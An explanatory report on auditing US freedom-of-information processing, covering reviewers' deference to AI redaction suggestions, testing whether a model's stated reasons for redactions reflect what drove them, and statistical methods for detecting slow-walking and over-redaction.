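Reviewers who rejected the software's "sensitive" label worked at about 188 words a minute, 16% slower than when they judged a document releasable without suggestions. With only eight reviewers, that difference could be chance. Accepting a "sensitive" label was slower still, at 165 words a minute, at least partly because the reviewer had to highlight the sensitive text. Redaction software makes accepting faster than rejecting, because the boxes are already drawn and the reviewer can accept them with a click, while rejecting them takes thought.

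Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, looked more closely at wrong suggestions. The researchers, from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested technical experts who use an official guide to decide whether documents are classified. In the first experiment, 14 experts read 24 paragraph-length excerpts about a weapon system. When a machine-learning program wrongly labelled a classified excerpt as unclassified and, as an explanation, highlighted the terms it had picked out, the experts' accuracy was 25% lower than without suggestions. When a second program made the same mistake without an explanation, accuracy did not fall significantly. An explanation may therefore make people more likely to accept a mistake, although the two programs differed in other ways too.

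The 25% drop concerns missed secrets, the opposite of over-redaction. When the software wrongly labelled an unclassified excerpt as classified, the experts who still judged it correctly took longer. Stites and colleagues do not report separately how many misjudged it.

In the second experiment, seven experts reviewed documents of up to 113 pages. Correct suggestions from the software doubled their accuracy on classified documents and saved 42% of their time, while wrong ones made no clear difference. However, the experts were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" label than when they correctly rejected one. The software made no mistakes on unclassified documents, so the experiment could not test whether people would accept a wrong "classified" label and keep a document secret needlessly.

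None of the three experiments used a language model. A fluent paragraph of legal reasoning might well persuade more reviewers than a list of highlighted terms.

Better software may not solve the problem, because people tend to miss things that rarely occur. If one in a hundred of the 148,813 redactions in HHS's main test was wrong, analysts would have to find about 1,500 mistakes among more than 147,000 correct redactions. They may also have little time to look. Bloomberg's *RFK Jr. Calendars Show Meetings With Lilly, Chipotle CEOs* reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, then led by Elon Musk, cut staff in HHS's FOIA offices in 2025. HHS expects the software to give analysts more time for "nuanced judgement calls", but that depends on how many analysts remain.

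An agency could test how readily reviewers defer to the software's redactions by planting mistakes. It might black out 200 clearly releasable sentences before the pages go to reviewers, then count how many of those redactions the reviewers remove. If they remove 150, they catch about three-quarters of such mistakes. The agency would have to remove the other 50 before release. A second group could review unredacted copies of the same pages, to show how many of those sentences people would have blacked out anyway.

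The promise of human approval can also make such testing less likely. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, federal policy treats AI as high-impact if its output can be a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The agency must then test it before use, train staff and monitor it for harm. An agency can argue that a suggested redaction is not such a basis because a person makes the decision. Homeland Security used similar reasoning when it downgraded a visa database, and it does not class its FOIA redaction tool as high-impact either. The argument fails if reviewers accept nearly every suggestion, because the suggestions then determine in practice what is redacted.

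### Can a reviewer trust the reason the model gives?

HHS's system gives a reason for each decision. For the email about ending the inspections before the budget hearing, a model might write, "This sentence is predecisional and deliberative because it recommends a course of action before the agency reached a final decision." A busy lawyer could have written that. The explanation would be false, but sound just as convincing, if the official had sent the email in April, after the cancellation.

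A language model generates each piece of text based on what came before. If it gives its answer first, it then generates a reason to fit that answer. Putting the reason first avoids this problem, but the stated reason may still not be what determined the answer. Larooij and Graus describe such explanations as "plausible (but not necessarily correct!)". For one of their prompts, they added reasoning steps to examples whose correct labels they already knew, so the reasoning in the model's examples was also justification after the fact. In the earlier test with the uranium miners, GPT-3.5 generated justifications for opposite answers about the same passage.

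McDonald and colleagues preferred simpler classifiers for their work because they could trace each prediction back to the terms that produced it. A reviewer might learn that "should" and "recommend" raised a sentence's score. That accurately explains the prediction, but it is a poor legal argument because it doesn't address the harm that release would cause. A language model may produce a well-worded legal reason that has little to do with why it flagged the sentence.

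An agency can test the model's reason for a redaction by changing the fact it relies on. If the reason is that the email came before the decision, the agency can change the date from 3 March to 3 April and run the software again. If the redaction and the reason both stay the same, the date probably had no effect. The agency should also change details that the reason does not mention, such as the sender's name. If that makes the redaction disappear, the reason left out something that mattered. Establishing a pattern would take a few hundred passages, because a single changed answer could be a fluke.

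The agency also needs to know whether the reasons help its reviewers. It could give half of them suggestions with reasons and the other half suggestions alone, then compare how many planted mistakes each group removes. It could also swap the reasons between similar passages. If few reviewers notice, they are probably not reading the reasons closely.

### What could automation do better than people?

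One argument for automation is that human reviewers are inconsistent. In the British experiment, individual reviewers working without suggestions wrongly withheld between 13% and 53% of the releasable documents. Two expert reviewers also disagreed on an earlier set of 150 documents, with an agreement score of 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A program that always treats the same text in the same way would make the result depend less on who reviews the file.

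The experiment only weakly supports this argument. With the imperfect classifier, reviewers still wrongly withheld between 7% and 40% of releasable documents. The average error rate fell, but the rates varied almost as much between reviewers as before. Complete consistency would also make wrongful redactions harder to detect, since a requester can sometimes spot one by finding another copy of the document in which the same line is visible.

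Finer redaction may be a stronger argument for automation. A tired reviewer with 300 emails may black out a whole paragraph because picking out clauses takes too long. A language model can mark a clause about as easily as a paragraph. The agency could also run the model on pages that a reviewer has withheld in full, to list sentences that look like facts that could be released separately. The reviewer could reject a wrong suggestion in a few seconds, and a person would still decide what to release.

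Automation could also help staff find old redactions that can now be lifted. HHS's new public website has more than 92,000 documents, and according to Bloomberg about three-quarters of them were already public. Some presumably have redactions that no longer make sense, either because the policy dispute is long over or because the reviewer never had to consider foreseeable harm. Staff with a backlog of new requests have little time to recheck them. A program could rank the redactions by how likely the text is to be releasable now, so staff could review the likeliest first.

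Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Adam Marshall proposes testing whether each use of AI gets as much non-exempt information as possible to the public as quickly as possible. A re-review of old redactions would be easy to judge by that standard, because the agency could count the passages it restored. The agency would need to have kept the unredacted originals, and it should not train the program on the redactions it wants to check.

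## Which response-time figures would reveal slow-walking?

The most revealing figure would be how long a finished file waits before the agency releases it. Suppose a reporter requests emails about a grain elevator, and reviewers finish with them on 4 August 2025, but the reporter doesn't receive them until 2 March 2026. Neither the queue for review nor the size of the request can explain that wait of nearly seven months. The Justice Department's annual summary doesn't include this figure. Its totals and averages show that FOIA is getting slower overall, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone is slowing it down on purpose.

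### The US baseline

The Department of Justice compiles its summary from the reports that agencies must file each year.

| Measure | Fiscal year 2015 | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 713,168 | 1,501,432 | 1,707,197 |
| Requests processed | 769,903 | 1,499,265 | 1,635,055 |
| Backlog at the end of the year | 102,828 | 267,056 | 339,671 |
| Average time for a simple request | 23 days | 44 days | 48.96 days |
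| Complex requests finished within 100 days | – | 81% | 75% |
| Full-time FOIA staff | 4,122 | 5,628 | 4,823 |

The backlog grew by 27% in the last year. The 2024 figure is well above Baron and Wilczek's, so the two series should not be combined into one trend. Over the decade, requests rose by 139% and staff by 17%.

The share of complex requests finished within 100 days fell from 81% in 2024 to 75% in 2025, but agencies finished about 109,000 more of these requests in total. The number finished within 100 days therefore rose, from roughly 590,000 to 629,000, though the number that took longer rose much faster.

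The Justice Department told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, that response times run until the agency gives a substantive response. An acknowledgement letter therefore doesn't stop the count, but a letter saying the agency found no records presumably does. These "no records" letters make up nearly 30% of closures.

Suppose an office takes five days to send a "no records" letter and 60 days to review actual records. If 30 of its 100 requests end in "no records", its average response time is 43.5 days. If a worse search raises the "no records" count to 50, the average falls to 32.5 days, and the office looks faster because it is finding less. Anyone who tracks response times should also track the share of "no records" responses, and calculate the wait separately for requests that led to a decision on content.

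### Why a longer wait proves little

In fiscal year 2025 agencies received 72,142 more requests than they closed, and the backlog rose by 72,615. The growth is about what one would expect if agencies couldn't keep up. But the total can't rule out slow-walking, because even 3,000 deliberately delayed requests would make up less than 1% of the backlog.

Record demand is one ordinary explanation for slow responses, and it comes partly from advocacy groups and corporations (Massoglia, 2026, *People are requesting more government records than ever*). Staff cuts are another, as the number of full-time FOIA staff fell by 14% in a year. Over the same period, requests closed per person rose from about 266 to 339, which could be due to better software, easier requests or quicker refusals.

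Staffing explains some of the differences between agencies. Among the 25 large agencies that OGIS compared, median backlog growth was 51% at the nine that lost more than a quarter of their FOIA staff and 40% at the eleven that lost a smaller share. At the five whose staff stayed level or grew, the median change was an 18% fall.

Some agencies don't fit the pattern. The Treasury lost 39% of its FOIA staff, and its backlog barely changed. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civil service, lost one of its 12 FOIA staff, and its backlog rose from 212 to 1,652. That rise is worth investigating, but the civil service was in upheaval that year, and the office may have received far more requests than usual. Anyone can check, because each agency's figures are available to download (Department of Justice, *Agency Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report Data Published on FOIA.gov*,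 2026).

The government shutdown can't explain any figure in the table, because fiscal year 2025 had ended on 30 September. The shutdown ran from 1 October to 12 November 2025, according to the FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026). The shutdown will distort the figures for 2026, though, and could explain about six weeks of the reporter's wait.

National figures also depend heavily on Homeland Security, which received 60% of all requests, accounted for just over half of the year's increase and held half of the backlog. A change in how it handles routine requests could move the national average, while a small agency's refusal to answer questions about one cancelled programme could go unnoticed.

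Some of the underlying data are plainly wrong. The Small Business Administration reported 287 full-time FOIA staff and processing costs of $12,736, or about $44 per person for the year. There are also doubts about the reported processing times. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, recommended in *Freedom of Information Act* that the Justice Department help agencies make these times more reliable, and the department agreed.

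A falling backlog would be equally hard to interpret. In 2008 the Justice Department claimed "remarkable improvements" in FOIA work, but a journalists' coalition found that backlogs shrank more because requests fell steeply than because agencies processed more of them (SEJ's *Study*, 2008). An agency can also shrink its backlog by closing old requests without answering them, as the Energy Department tried to do.

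Requesters often infer intent from figures that show only delay. When the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, asked the White House budget office for a political appointee's calendar, the office estimated that it would take three to five years. The group's Brett Hartl told the news site NOTUS that only "a very conscious decision to slow-walk" could explain this. He may be right, since a calendar is usually a short record that is easy to find, but the estimate may mostly reflect the queue ahead of the request. Checking how long the same office takes to process equally short records that embarrass nobody would show which explanation is right.

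Agencies' court filings in at least 26 cases linked staff cuts to a reduced ability to answer requests, according to a Washington Post count cited by NOTUS. The filings are decent evidence that those agencies were overloaded, but they don't show that the agencies delayed all requests equally.

### How an average can hide the slow cases

The Justice Department does not say how it calculated the 48.96-day figure for simple requests, but it probably averaged the agencies' averages, counting a tiny commission as much as Homeland Security. Homeland Security and the Justice Department processed 70% of all requests and averaged 20 days or less on simple ones. Veterans Affairs processed another 8% and averaged between 20 and 30 days. If simple requests are spread among agencies roughly as all requests are, the remaining agencies together would have to average at least 148 days for the average simple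 request to take 49. Yet most agencies reported averages of 30 days or less.

The effect can be very large for complex requests. *40 Months?*, by the spending-transparency campaign group Open the Books, gives an average of 267 days across 416 agencies. Only 117 agencies are subject to FOIA, so the 416 must include offices within them. The Justice Department publishes the share of complex requests in each band of waiting time. Even if every request took the longest time in its band, and those in the top band (over 400 days) averaged 1,000 days, the average would have been only about 100 days in both 2024 and 2025.

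Both kinds of average are valid, one as a description of the typical office and the other of the typical request. But someone who compares an office average from one year with a request average from another could easily mistake the difference in method for slow-walking.

Half of all complex requests closed in 2025 took 40 days or less, which is shorter than the supposed average for a simple request. This median is usually a better guide than the average to an ordinary requester's experience. But it is little help in detecting slow-walking, because an agency could hold back the most sensitive tenth of its requests forever without changing the median much.

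More seriously, these figures include only closed requests. An agency looks fast if it closes easy requests and leaves hard ones open, then looks slow in the year it closes the hard ones. In 2025 the share of closed complex requests that had taken more than 400 days fell from 3.5% to 2.3%. The times of closed requests can't show whether agencies had fewer very old requests to close or left more of them open.

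### Counting the requests that are still open

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They use a survival curve, which shows the estimated share of patients alive after each length of time. For FOIA, the curve would show the estimated share of requests still open after each number of days.

Suppose the safety agency has ten requests of similar size. It closed five of them, after 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 days. The other five have been open for 50, 90, 200, 250 and 300 days. The closed requests took 50 days on average, which sounds fairly good.

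The curve starts with 100% of requests open. At each age when a request closes, the curve falls to its previous level multiplied by the fraction of requests that had reached that age and remained open. A request that is still open is included only up to its present age, because nobody knows yet when it will close.

| Days since the request | Requests observed up to that age | Number closed on that day | Estimated share still open |
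|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 30 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 40 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 60 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 44% |

Only six requests count at day 60, because four have closed or dropped out. One of the six closes, so the estimated share still open falls from 70% to 58% (70% × 5/6). At day 100 it falls to 44% (58% × 3/4), and it stays there because nothing closes later. The share first drops below half at day 100, so the estimated median wait is 100 days, twice the average for closed requests.

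Suppose the three oldest open requests are about the cancelled grain elevator programme and the other seven are about routine inspections. Plotting the two groups separately shows the share of routine requests still open falling to zero by day 100, while the share for the cancellation stays at 100% for at least 200 days. The 50-day average included none of the requests about the cancellation. Three requests are too few to prove anything, but the same gap across 200 requests would be hard to dismiss.

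If the agency answered the 300-day request, its average response time for closed requests would rise from 50 days to about 92, but the survival curve would correctly show an improvement.

A survival curve can mislead too. It assumes that recent requests will move at about the same pace as older ones did, which may not hold after a large staff cut. The curve also depends on what the analyst counts as an answer. If the agency closed the three requests about the cancellation because the requesters missed a "still interested" letter, and the analyst counted those closures as answers, the curve would fall to zero although nobody had received a record. A better plot would show the shares of requests answered, closed unanswered and still open over time.

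### Comparing requests that should take equally long

Even a good survival curve needs a comparison. The most informative comparisons are between groups of requests that take roughly the same amount of work but differ in one thing that shouldn't affect the wait.

| Comparison | Data needed | Innocent explanations for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive and routine topics | Text of each request, pages reviewed, offices searched, all dates, open cases | More exempt text; consultation with other agencies; legal review |
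| Journalists and companies | The same, plus the type of requester | Journalists ask broader questions; companies ask for standard documents |
| Before and after new software | Dates for at least a year on either side, from the changed office and a similar unchanged one | Training; a different mix of requests; staff cuts in only one office |
| Finished files awaiting release | The dates of final review and release, and who had the file in between | A supervisor's sign-off; a late consultation; an unpaid fee |

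Whoever analyzes the response times has to decide which topics are sensitive before looking at them. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a topic sensitive because the agency was slow to answer requests about it.

Wood and Lewis (2017), in *Agency Performance Challenges and Agency Politicization*, tested the first comparison on 132 federal agencies. On 9 May 2011 they sent each agency one request for its log of FOIA requests from 2010 and another for a list of the 2010 requests in which a political appointee had been personally involved. That list might embarrass the agency but should not have been hard to compile.

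After a year, agencies had answered 74% of the requests. If each unanswered request is counted as taking a full year, the routine request took an average of 96 days and the sensitive one 147. Much of that gap comes from how the average treats unanswered requests, so it is weaker evidence of slow-walking than it looks. In a statistical model that accounted for open requests, agency size and workload, the sensitive request took only an estimated nine days longer.

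Wood and Lewis also checked whether politics widened the gap. They treated an agency as more politicised if it was close to the president or if its FOIA office was in the office of its politically appointed head. Agencies in the Executive Office of the President took about 34 days longer to answer than independent commissions. But politicised agencies showed no extra delay on the sensitive request. If appointees had been holding up embarrassing answers, the extra delay should have been largest there. Wood and Lewis think poor management, or low priority for FOIA work, is a more likely explanation.

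They concede that their sensitive request may not have been sensitive enough to attract an appointee's attention. In 69 of the 87 answers to it, the agency said it had no such records. An early paper, Lewis and Wood (2011), reported that agencies with proportionally more appointees tended to respond more slowly and withhold more, but the 2017 article found little evidence of the extra withholding.

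Response times can depend heavily on who is asking. A few months before Wood and Lewis made their request, Darrell Issa, who chaired the House oversight committee, asked 107 agencies for the same kind of log, covering more years, and got answers in 29 days on average. Most agencies had therefore already produced the records when Wood and Lewis asked for them, yet still took much longer to answer. The true gap is smaller than the one between 29 and 96 days, because the longest time recorded for Issa was 95 days, while an unanswered public request counted as 366 days. Even so, many agencies evidently could work faster when it mattered to them. Giving Congress priority is legitimate, but the difference is a reason to doubt an agency that calls a delay unavoidable.

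A comparison between journalists and companies would be harder to interpret. A company that asks for one inspection report should get it sooner than a journalist who asks for every email about a cancelled programme. In a fair test, both would ask for the same records. Two experiments of this type found no effect on response rates. One varied the requester's elite status in Mexico, and the other varied the requester's political donations in the United States. Each used only a few hundred requests, so they could have missed a small effect.

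Requests for expedited processing are another useful comparison, because the agency doesn't have to find or review any records before it decides whether to grant them. In fiscal year 2025, agencies decided 91% of these requests within the ten-day limit and missed the limit for about 6,600. If journalists' requests on embarrassing subjects were much more common among those 6,600 than among the rest, the volume of records could not explain the difference, but careless handling of incoming mail still could if it affected some offices more than others.

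### Sending the same request to many offices

When several agencies receive the same request from the same person, differences in their response times can't be due to the wording or the requester. In *Electoral Incentives and Government Transparency*, Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen (2025) started with 99,396 requests that people had sent through MuckRock's website from 2010 to 2024, often to many agencies at once. They compared state and city agencies facing an election with agencies that had received the same request but had no election coming up.

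A request counted as a failure if the agency rejected it or released the records only after the election. On average, an approaching election made no difference. But in the quarter of states with the highest rates of corruption convictions, it raised the failure rate by 11.1 percentage points, from a base of about 37%. In the other states, the rate fell slightly, if it changed at all.

This is probably the best evidence that political incentives can affect answers to information requests, but it is weaker evidence of slow-walking because the increase came mainly from rejections. Delay alone had no clear link with corruption in the full sample, though it had one for journalists' requests. The study covers state and city agencies, so the result may not apply to federal ones.

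Formal rules may be a poor guide to which governments answer requests. According to a ProMarket article on the study (2026), states with more corruption prosecutions reject more requests, even when the requests are identical, while states with stronger laws on paper are not systematically less corrupt. An auditor should therefore base comparisons on how similar agencies handle the same request rather than on what their statutes require.

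A matched test would need roughly 320 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 37% to 48%. Careful pairing would reduce the number somewhat, but a newspaper that sends 20 pairs could easily miss an effect of this size or mistake chance for a pattern.

It also matters how often agencies fail to answer when they have nothing to hide. For *Transparency at the Parish Pump*, Worthy, John and Vannoni emailed 4,312 English parish councils, the lowest tier of local government, asking for a list of councillors and their responsibilities. Half received a formal request under the British Freedom of Information Act, and half received an informal request labelled as such. Two months later, 20.62% had answered the formal request and 9.21% the informal one. Invoking the law more than doubled the response rate, but nearly four in five councils that received the formal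 request still had not provided this harmless information.

Many of the clerks worked part-time, and some of the emails probably went to junk folders. The experiment recorded whether councils answered and how fully, but not how fast. Worthy and colleagues warn against assuming that a slow response means resistance, since delay is common throughout freedom-of-information systems and small bodies often lack staff and experience. When researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch municipalities, which have more staff, 89% answered the formal request and 65% the informal one. The share of requests that normally go unanswered can differ greatly between two countries with similar laws, so an auditor has to measure it for the kind of office under suspicion.

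The same method could test sorting software. A researcher could send two requests for the same number of pages, one about routine inspections and one about the cancelled programme, to each of several offices, some with the software and some without. If the request about the programme went into the slow track more often than the other, but only at offices using the software, the software would be a plausible cause.

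### Before and after new software

Agencies often install new software because they are already in trouble, so simply comparing waits before and after can make the software look responsible for delays that would have happened anyway. An office that kept its old system can serve as a control.

Suppose the safety agency's Washington office starts using software to sort requests in January, while its Denver office carries on as before. These are the median waits, estimated from survival curves:

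| Office and type of request | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, routine | 50 days | 65 days | +15 |
| Washington, sensitive | 70 days | 130 days | +60 |
| Denver, routine | 50 days | 65 days | +15 |
| Denver, sensitive | 70 days | 90 days | +20 |

Response times for sensitive requests rose by 60 days in Washington and by 20 days in Denver, which had no new software. Routine requests slowed equally in both offices, so general overload in Washington is unlikely to explain its additional 40 days.

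The comparison works only if response times at the two offices had been following the same trend before January. If Washington's sensitive requests had already been taking several weeks longer each year, that trend could account for much of the 40 days. An auditor should also check that the new system did not change how the office measures waiting time. For example, if the old system counted from when a clerk opened a request and the new one counts from when it arrives, waits will appear longer as soon as the system changes.

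Good data would show that an extra delay for sensitive requests began when the office introduced the software. The delay could still come from a classifier that wrongly labels unfamiliar wording as complex, or from an official who used the changeover to slow down requests on certain subjects.

### Finished files awaiting release

Most of the honest reasons for delay arise during the search and the line-by-line review, which are complete by the time a file is finished. Some waiting after that is still normal. Ginger Quintero-McCall, who worked in a federal FOIA office until 2025, told NOTUS that every administration ensures there is political approval for FOIA processing. A busy appointee could hold up a file for a week without bad intent.

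The agency could compare how long files on different subjects wait for sign-off. If routine files wait three days and files about the cancelled programme wait 90, search and review time can't explain the gap. Consultation might explain it if the file shows that another agency raised a question after the review.

It could also check whether releases bunch just after an event. Suppose the agency finished 40 sensitive and 40 routine files in the two months before the budget hearing. It released 30 of the routine files before the hearing but only four of the sensitive ones, then released the other 36 sensitive files the week after. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, but the lawyers who sign off sensitive files might have been busy preparing for the hearing. If so, their other work should have stalled as well.

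None of this is possible without the dates. The FOIA Advisory Committee has asked Congress to make agencies publish their request logs in machine-readable form at least quarterly, or twice a year if they receive fewer than 100 requests. That would help outsiders compare topics, especially if the logs included closing dates and page counts. But the log that Wood and Lewis asked for contained only a request number, the requester's name and a description of the records. An agency would need to add the date review ended for outsiders to see how long finished files were waiting.

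Dates can show that something is wrong, but not who intended it. In January 2015, a month before a closely contested mayoral election, journalists asked the Chicago police for records about an officer's killing of 17-year-old Laquan McDonald. The police refused, citing an open investigation, and released the records in November after a court fight. The timing alone could have reflected ordinary caution about the investigation. As Fisman and colleagues recount, only later disclosures, including more than 3,000 internal emails, revealed that the mayor's office and city lawyers had coordinated to withhold the records until after the vote.

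## Which redaction figures would reveal over-withholding?

The US Justice Department's annual redaction figures count requests, so a request with one hidden phone number can count the same as one with a thousand blacked-out pages. An agency could therefore double the amount of text it redacts without changing any of these figures. To detect over-redaction, an auditor needs to know how much text the agency withholds and needs someone to read the redacted text.

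### What the federal figures show

In fiscal year 2025, agencies decided 824,767 requests by considering whether the exemptions applied. They released everything in 18.9% of these cases (about 156,000), released part in 74.82% (about 617,000) and denied 6.28% in full (about 52,000), according to the Department of Justice.

As a share of all closed requests, including those closed on procedural grounds, full releases fell from 38% in 2010 to 16% in fiscal year 2023, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*. MuckRock gives 12.1% for 2024, and the Justice Department's figure for 2025 is 9.54%. The number of full releases also fell by roughly 25,000 in the last year, although agencies closed about 136,000 more requests.

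A rise in procedural closures can't explain the whole decline in the full-release rate since 2010. Because content decisions are only some of the closed requests, agencies must have released everything in at least 38% of their content decisions in 2010, compared with 18.9% in 2025.

This is still weak evidence of over-redaction. Requests may have shifted towards records full of private details. A change at Homeland Security alone, which closed 61% of all requests in 2025, could have caused this. Better software could also legitimately lower the share of full releases, because a full release becomes a partial one when a program finds a private mobile number that a reviewer would have missed.

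The mix of exemptions is similarly hard to interpret.

| Exemption | Share of all citations, fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|
| 6 (personal privacy) | 36.02% |
| 7(C) (privacy in law-enforcement records) | 25.07% |
| 7(E) (law-enforcement techniques) | 23.45% |
| 3 (secrecy under another statute) | 7.11% |
| 5 (internal advice and other privileged material) | 6.03% |
| All others | about 2.3% |

In its handbook for these annual reports, the Department of Justice (2024) tells agencies to count each exemption once per request, however often they use it. In the handbook's example, Exemption 3 covers one passage, Exemption 5 covers three and Exemption 6 covers eight, and the agency reports one use of each. If all 148,813 redactions in HHS's main test had belonged to one request, they would have added at most 14 citations, one for each category the Justice Department tracks.

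Internal advice could make up far more or far less of the withheld text than the 6% figure for Exemption 5. Changes are easier to spot in each agency's own annual figures than in the national total, which a few large departments dominate.

### What "released in part" hides

The safety agency reports a partial release whether it hides one mobile number in the reporter's 300 emails or releases one staff newsletter and blacks out the other 299 emails. Under the handbook, partial releases also include some requests in which the agency withheld nothing, such as when it releases one of two requested documents in full and has no record of the other. Full denials include Glomar responses, in which the agency refuses to confirm or deny that the records exist, so there may be no text to count.

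MuckRock describes partial releases as "often heavily redacted". That may well be true, but the federal figures can't confirm it. No agency or country appears to regularly publish the share of text it withholds. US agencies should have some of the data, since FOIA generally requires them to estimate how much material they deny in each case, but the annual summary doesn't add up these estimates.

The proposed reform of request logs would not show how much agencies withhold either. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Statutory Reform Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* lists 13 fields that every log should contain. They include the result and the exemptions cited, but not the number of pages or words withheld. Adding a field for that number should be fairly easy for an agency whose redaction software already stores the position of every redaction box.

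An agency's mistakes also stay in its annual figures after it has corrected them. Under the handbook, the agency counts a request sent back on appeal as a new request. If it denies a request in full, loses the appeal and then releases everything, its figures show one denial and one full release, with nothing to mark the denial as a mistake.

### Measuring how much an agency withholds

Four measures would give a much better idea of how heavily an agency redacts, but a change in the mix of records can distort all of them.

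| Measure | Calculation | What can change it while reviewers behave the same |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words withheld | Words blacked out ÷ all words in the relevant records | More requests for medical or personnel files |
| Redactions per page | Boxes ÷ pages | More address lists and spreadsheets |
| Exemptions per redaction | Exemption codes ÷ boxes | More law-enforcement files, where one name may fall under both 6 and 7(C) |
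| Reversal of suggestions | Suggested redactions that reviewers remove ÷ all suggested redactions | More phone numbers, which reviewers seldom dispute |

The share of words withheld is probably the best single measure, because it gives a fully redacted page more weight than a redacted phone number. Outsiders can roughly estimate it from the area of the redaction boxes, but only the agency can count the words on pages it withheld entirely.

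The measure can point the wrong way when the caseload changes. In this invented example, an office handles policy emails and medical files, and it withholds more of both in the second year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy emails, as a share of all words | 80% | 95% |
| Words withheld in policy emails | 10% | 15% |
| Medical files, as a share of all words | 20% | 5% |
| Words withheld in medical files | 60% | 65% |
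| **Words withheld overall** | **20%** | **17.5%** |
| Words withheld overall, using year 1's mix | 20% | 25% |

The overall share falls from 20% to 17.5% because the office received fewer medical files. The last row removes this effect by applying the second year's rates to the first year's mix of records (80% × 15% + 20% × 65% = 25%). An outsider could make this correction only if the agency published the share for each type of record.

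The number of redactions per page can fall even when an agency withholds more text. If a reviewer replaces twelve small boxes with one box over the whole page, the count drops from twelve to one. The agency should therefore publish this figure alongside the share of pages that are fully redacted.

A rise in exemptions cited per redaction might mean that new software attaches every ground that could conceivably apply, leaving the requester to dispute each one. It might also mean that the office received more police files. Comparing similar records from before and after the office adopted the software should usually separate the two explanations. The federal figures can't be used to measure exemptions per redaction because they count each exemption only once per request.

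The reversal rate would show how reviewers use the software, but only if the agency reports it by exemption. Suppose that in one month a program suggests redacting 10,000 phone numbers, and 500 pieces of advice under the deliberative process privilege. Reviewers reject 10 of the phone-number suggestions and 150 of the advice suggestions. They reversed only 1.5% of all suggestions, but 30% of those under the privilege. If the program flags twice as many phone numbers the next month and nothing else changes, the overall rate falls to 0.8%, and the program seems to have improved.

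Even for a single exemption, a 2% reversal rate could mean that the program is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch every mistake, or that it is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers catch one mistake in ten.

### Checking the redactions themselves

A redaction rate can't show whether the redactions were lawful. One agency may lawfully black out 60% of a medical file, while another that blacks out only 2% of an inspection report may wrongly hide the finding that three elevators had too much dust.

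Blind re-review is the most direct way to detect over-withholding. The auditor draws a random sample of redactions from finished requests and retrieves the original pages. Before showing them to experts, the auditor removes the redaction boxes, exemption codes and any software-generated reasons. The auditor also mixes in passages that the agency released, so the experts can't assume that the agency redacted every passage they see. The released passages also let the auditor estimate under-redaction.

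Two experts from outside the office then judge each passage separately. They need to know who sent and received the message, when, and what the agency had decided by then. They should apply the law as it stood on the day of the response, including the foreseeable-harm test. The share of sampled passages they would have released is the estimated rate of wrongful redaction.

A simple random sample of redactions might contain mostly names and phone numbers. If the worry is that the office is withholding embarrassing policy advice, the auditor should draw a separate sample of Exemption 5 redactions.

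That also avoids a misleading improvement. An office that makes 1,000 redactions, 100 of them wrongful, has a rate of 10%. If it then adds 1,000 correct redactions of phone numbers, the rate halves to 5%, but the public is still missing the same 100 passages. (This rate is one minus precision, not the false-positive rate.)

### How many redactions to re-read

Suppose an agency's rate of wrongful redaction is 10% and an auditor wants to know whether new software has raised it to 15%. A common formula for the number of redactions to re-read in each period is

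n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 682

A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so about 690 redactions from before the change and 690 from after it should be enough. If two experts each spend two minutes on every redaction, reviewing the sample from each period takes 46 hours of expert time. That is a modest amount of time for an agency that plans to use the software on 100,000 requests.

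Smaller changes require much larger samples to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 redactions in each period, compared with about 200 for a rise from 10% to 20%.

The formula is also valid only if redactions are independent, but one reviewer may repeat a mistake throughout a file. If the auditor takes ten redactions from each of 69 requests, and mistakes within a request have a correlation of 0.1, the sample has to be 1.9 times as large (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 1,310 redactions. Taking one redaction from each of 690 requests avoids this problem, but the auditor has to give more weight to requests with many redactions.

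### When the experts disagree

The experts, like the two lawyers who marked the Clinton papers, will not always agree on what the law allows. If an auditor used the lawyer more inclined to withhold before the software change and the one more inclined to release afterwards, wrongful redactions could appear to rise even if they had not. The same experts should judge redactions from both periods, in mixed order and without knowing which period each came from.

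Random mistakes by the experts also make a real change harder to detect. If experts judge 10% of proper redactions wrongful and approve 20% of wrongful ones, they will report a rate of 17% when the true rate of wrongful redaction is 10% (80% of the wrongful tenth plus 10% of the rest). When the true rate is 15%, they will report 20.5%. They therefore see a rise of 3.5 percentage points instead of five, and detecting it takes about 1,950 redactions in each period, nearly three times as many as error-free experts would need.

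Reporting a range is more honest than classifying every redaction as right or wrong. Of 690 redactions, the two experts might agree that the agency should have released 60, agree that it was right to withhold 540, and disagree about the other 90. The rate of wrongful redaction is then between 8.7% and 21.7%, depending on how many of the disputed redactions were wrong. The 60 are the strongest evidence against the agency. The 90 may only show that the law is unclear, though a pattern of resolving nearly every unclear case in favour of secrecy would be worth questioning.

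A third expert could settle the cases on which the first two disagree, or the first two could discuss them. But discussion can shift the result in one direction, as it did with the Clinton papers, where the shift was towards withholding. The auditor should therefore also publish the experts' judgements from before the discussion.

### Test documents with agreed answers

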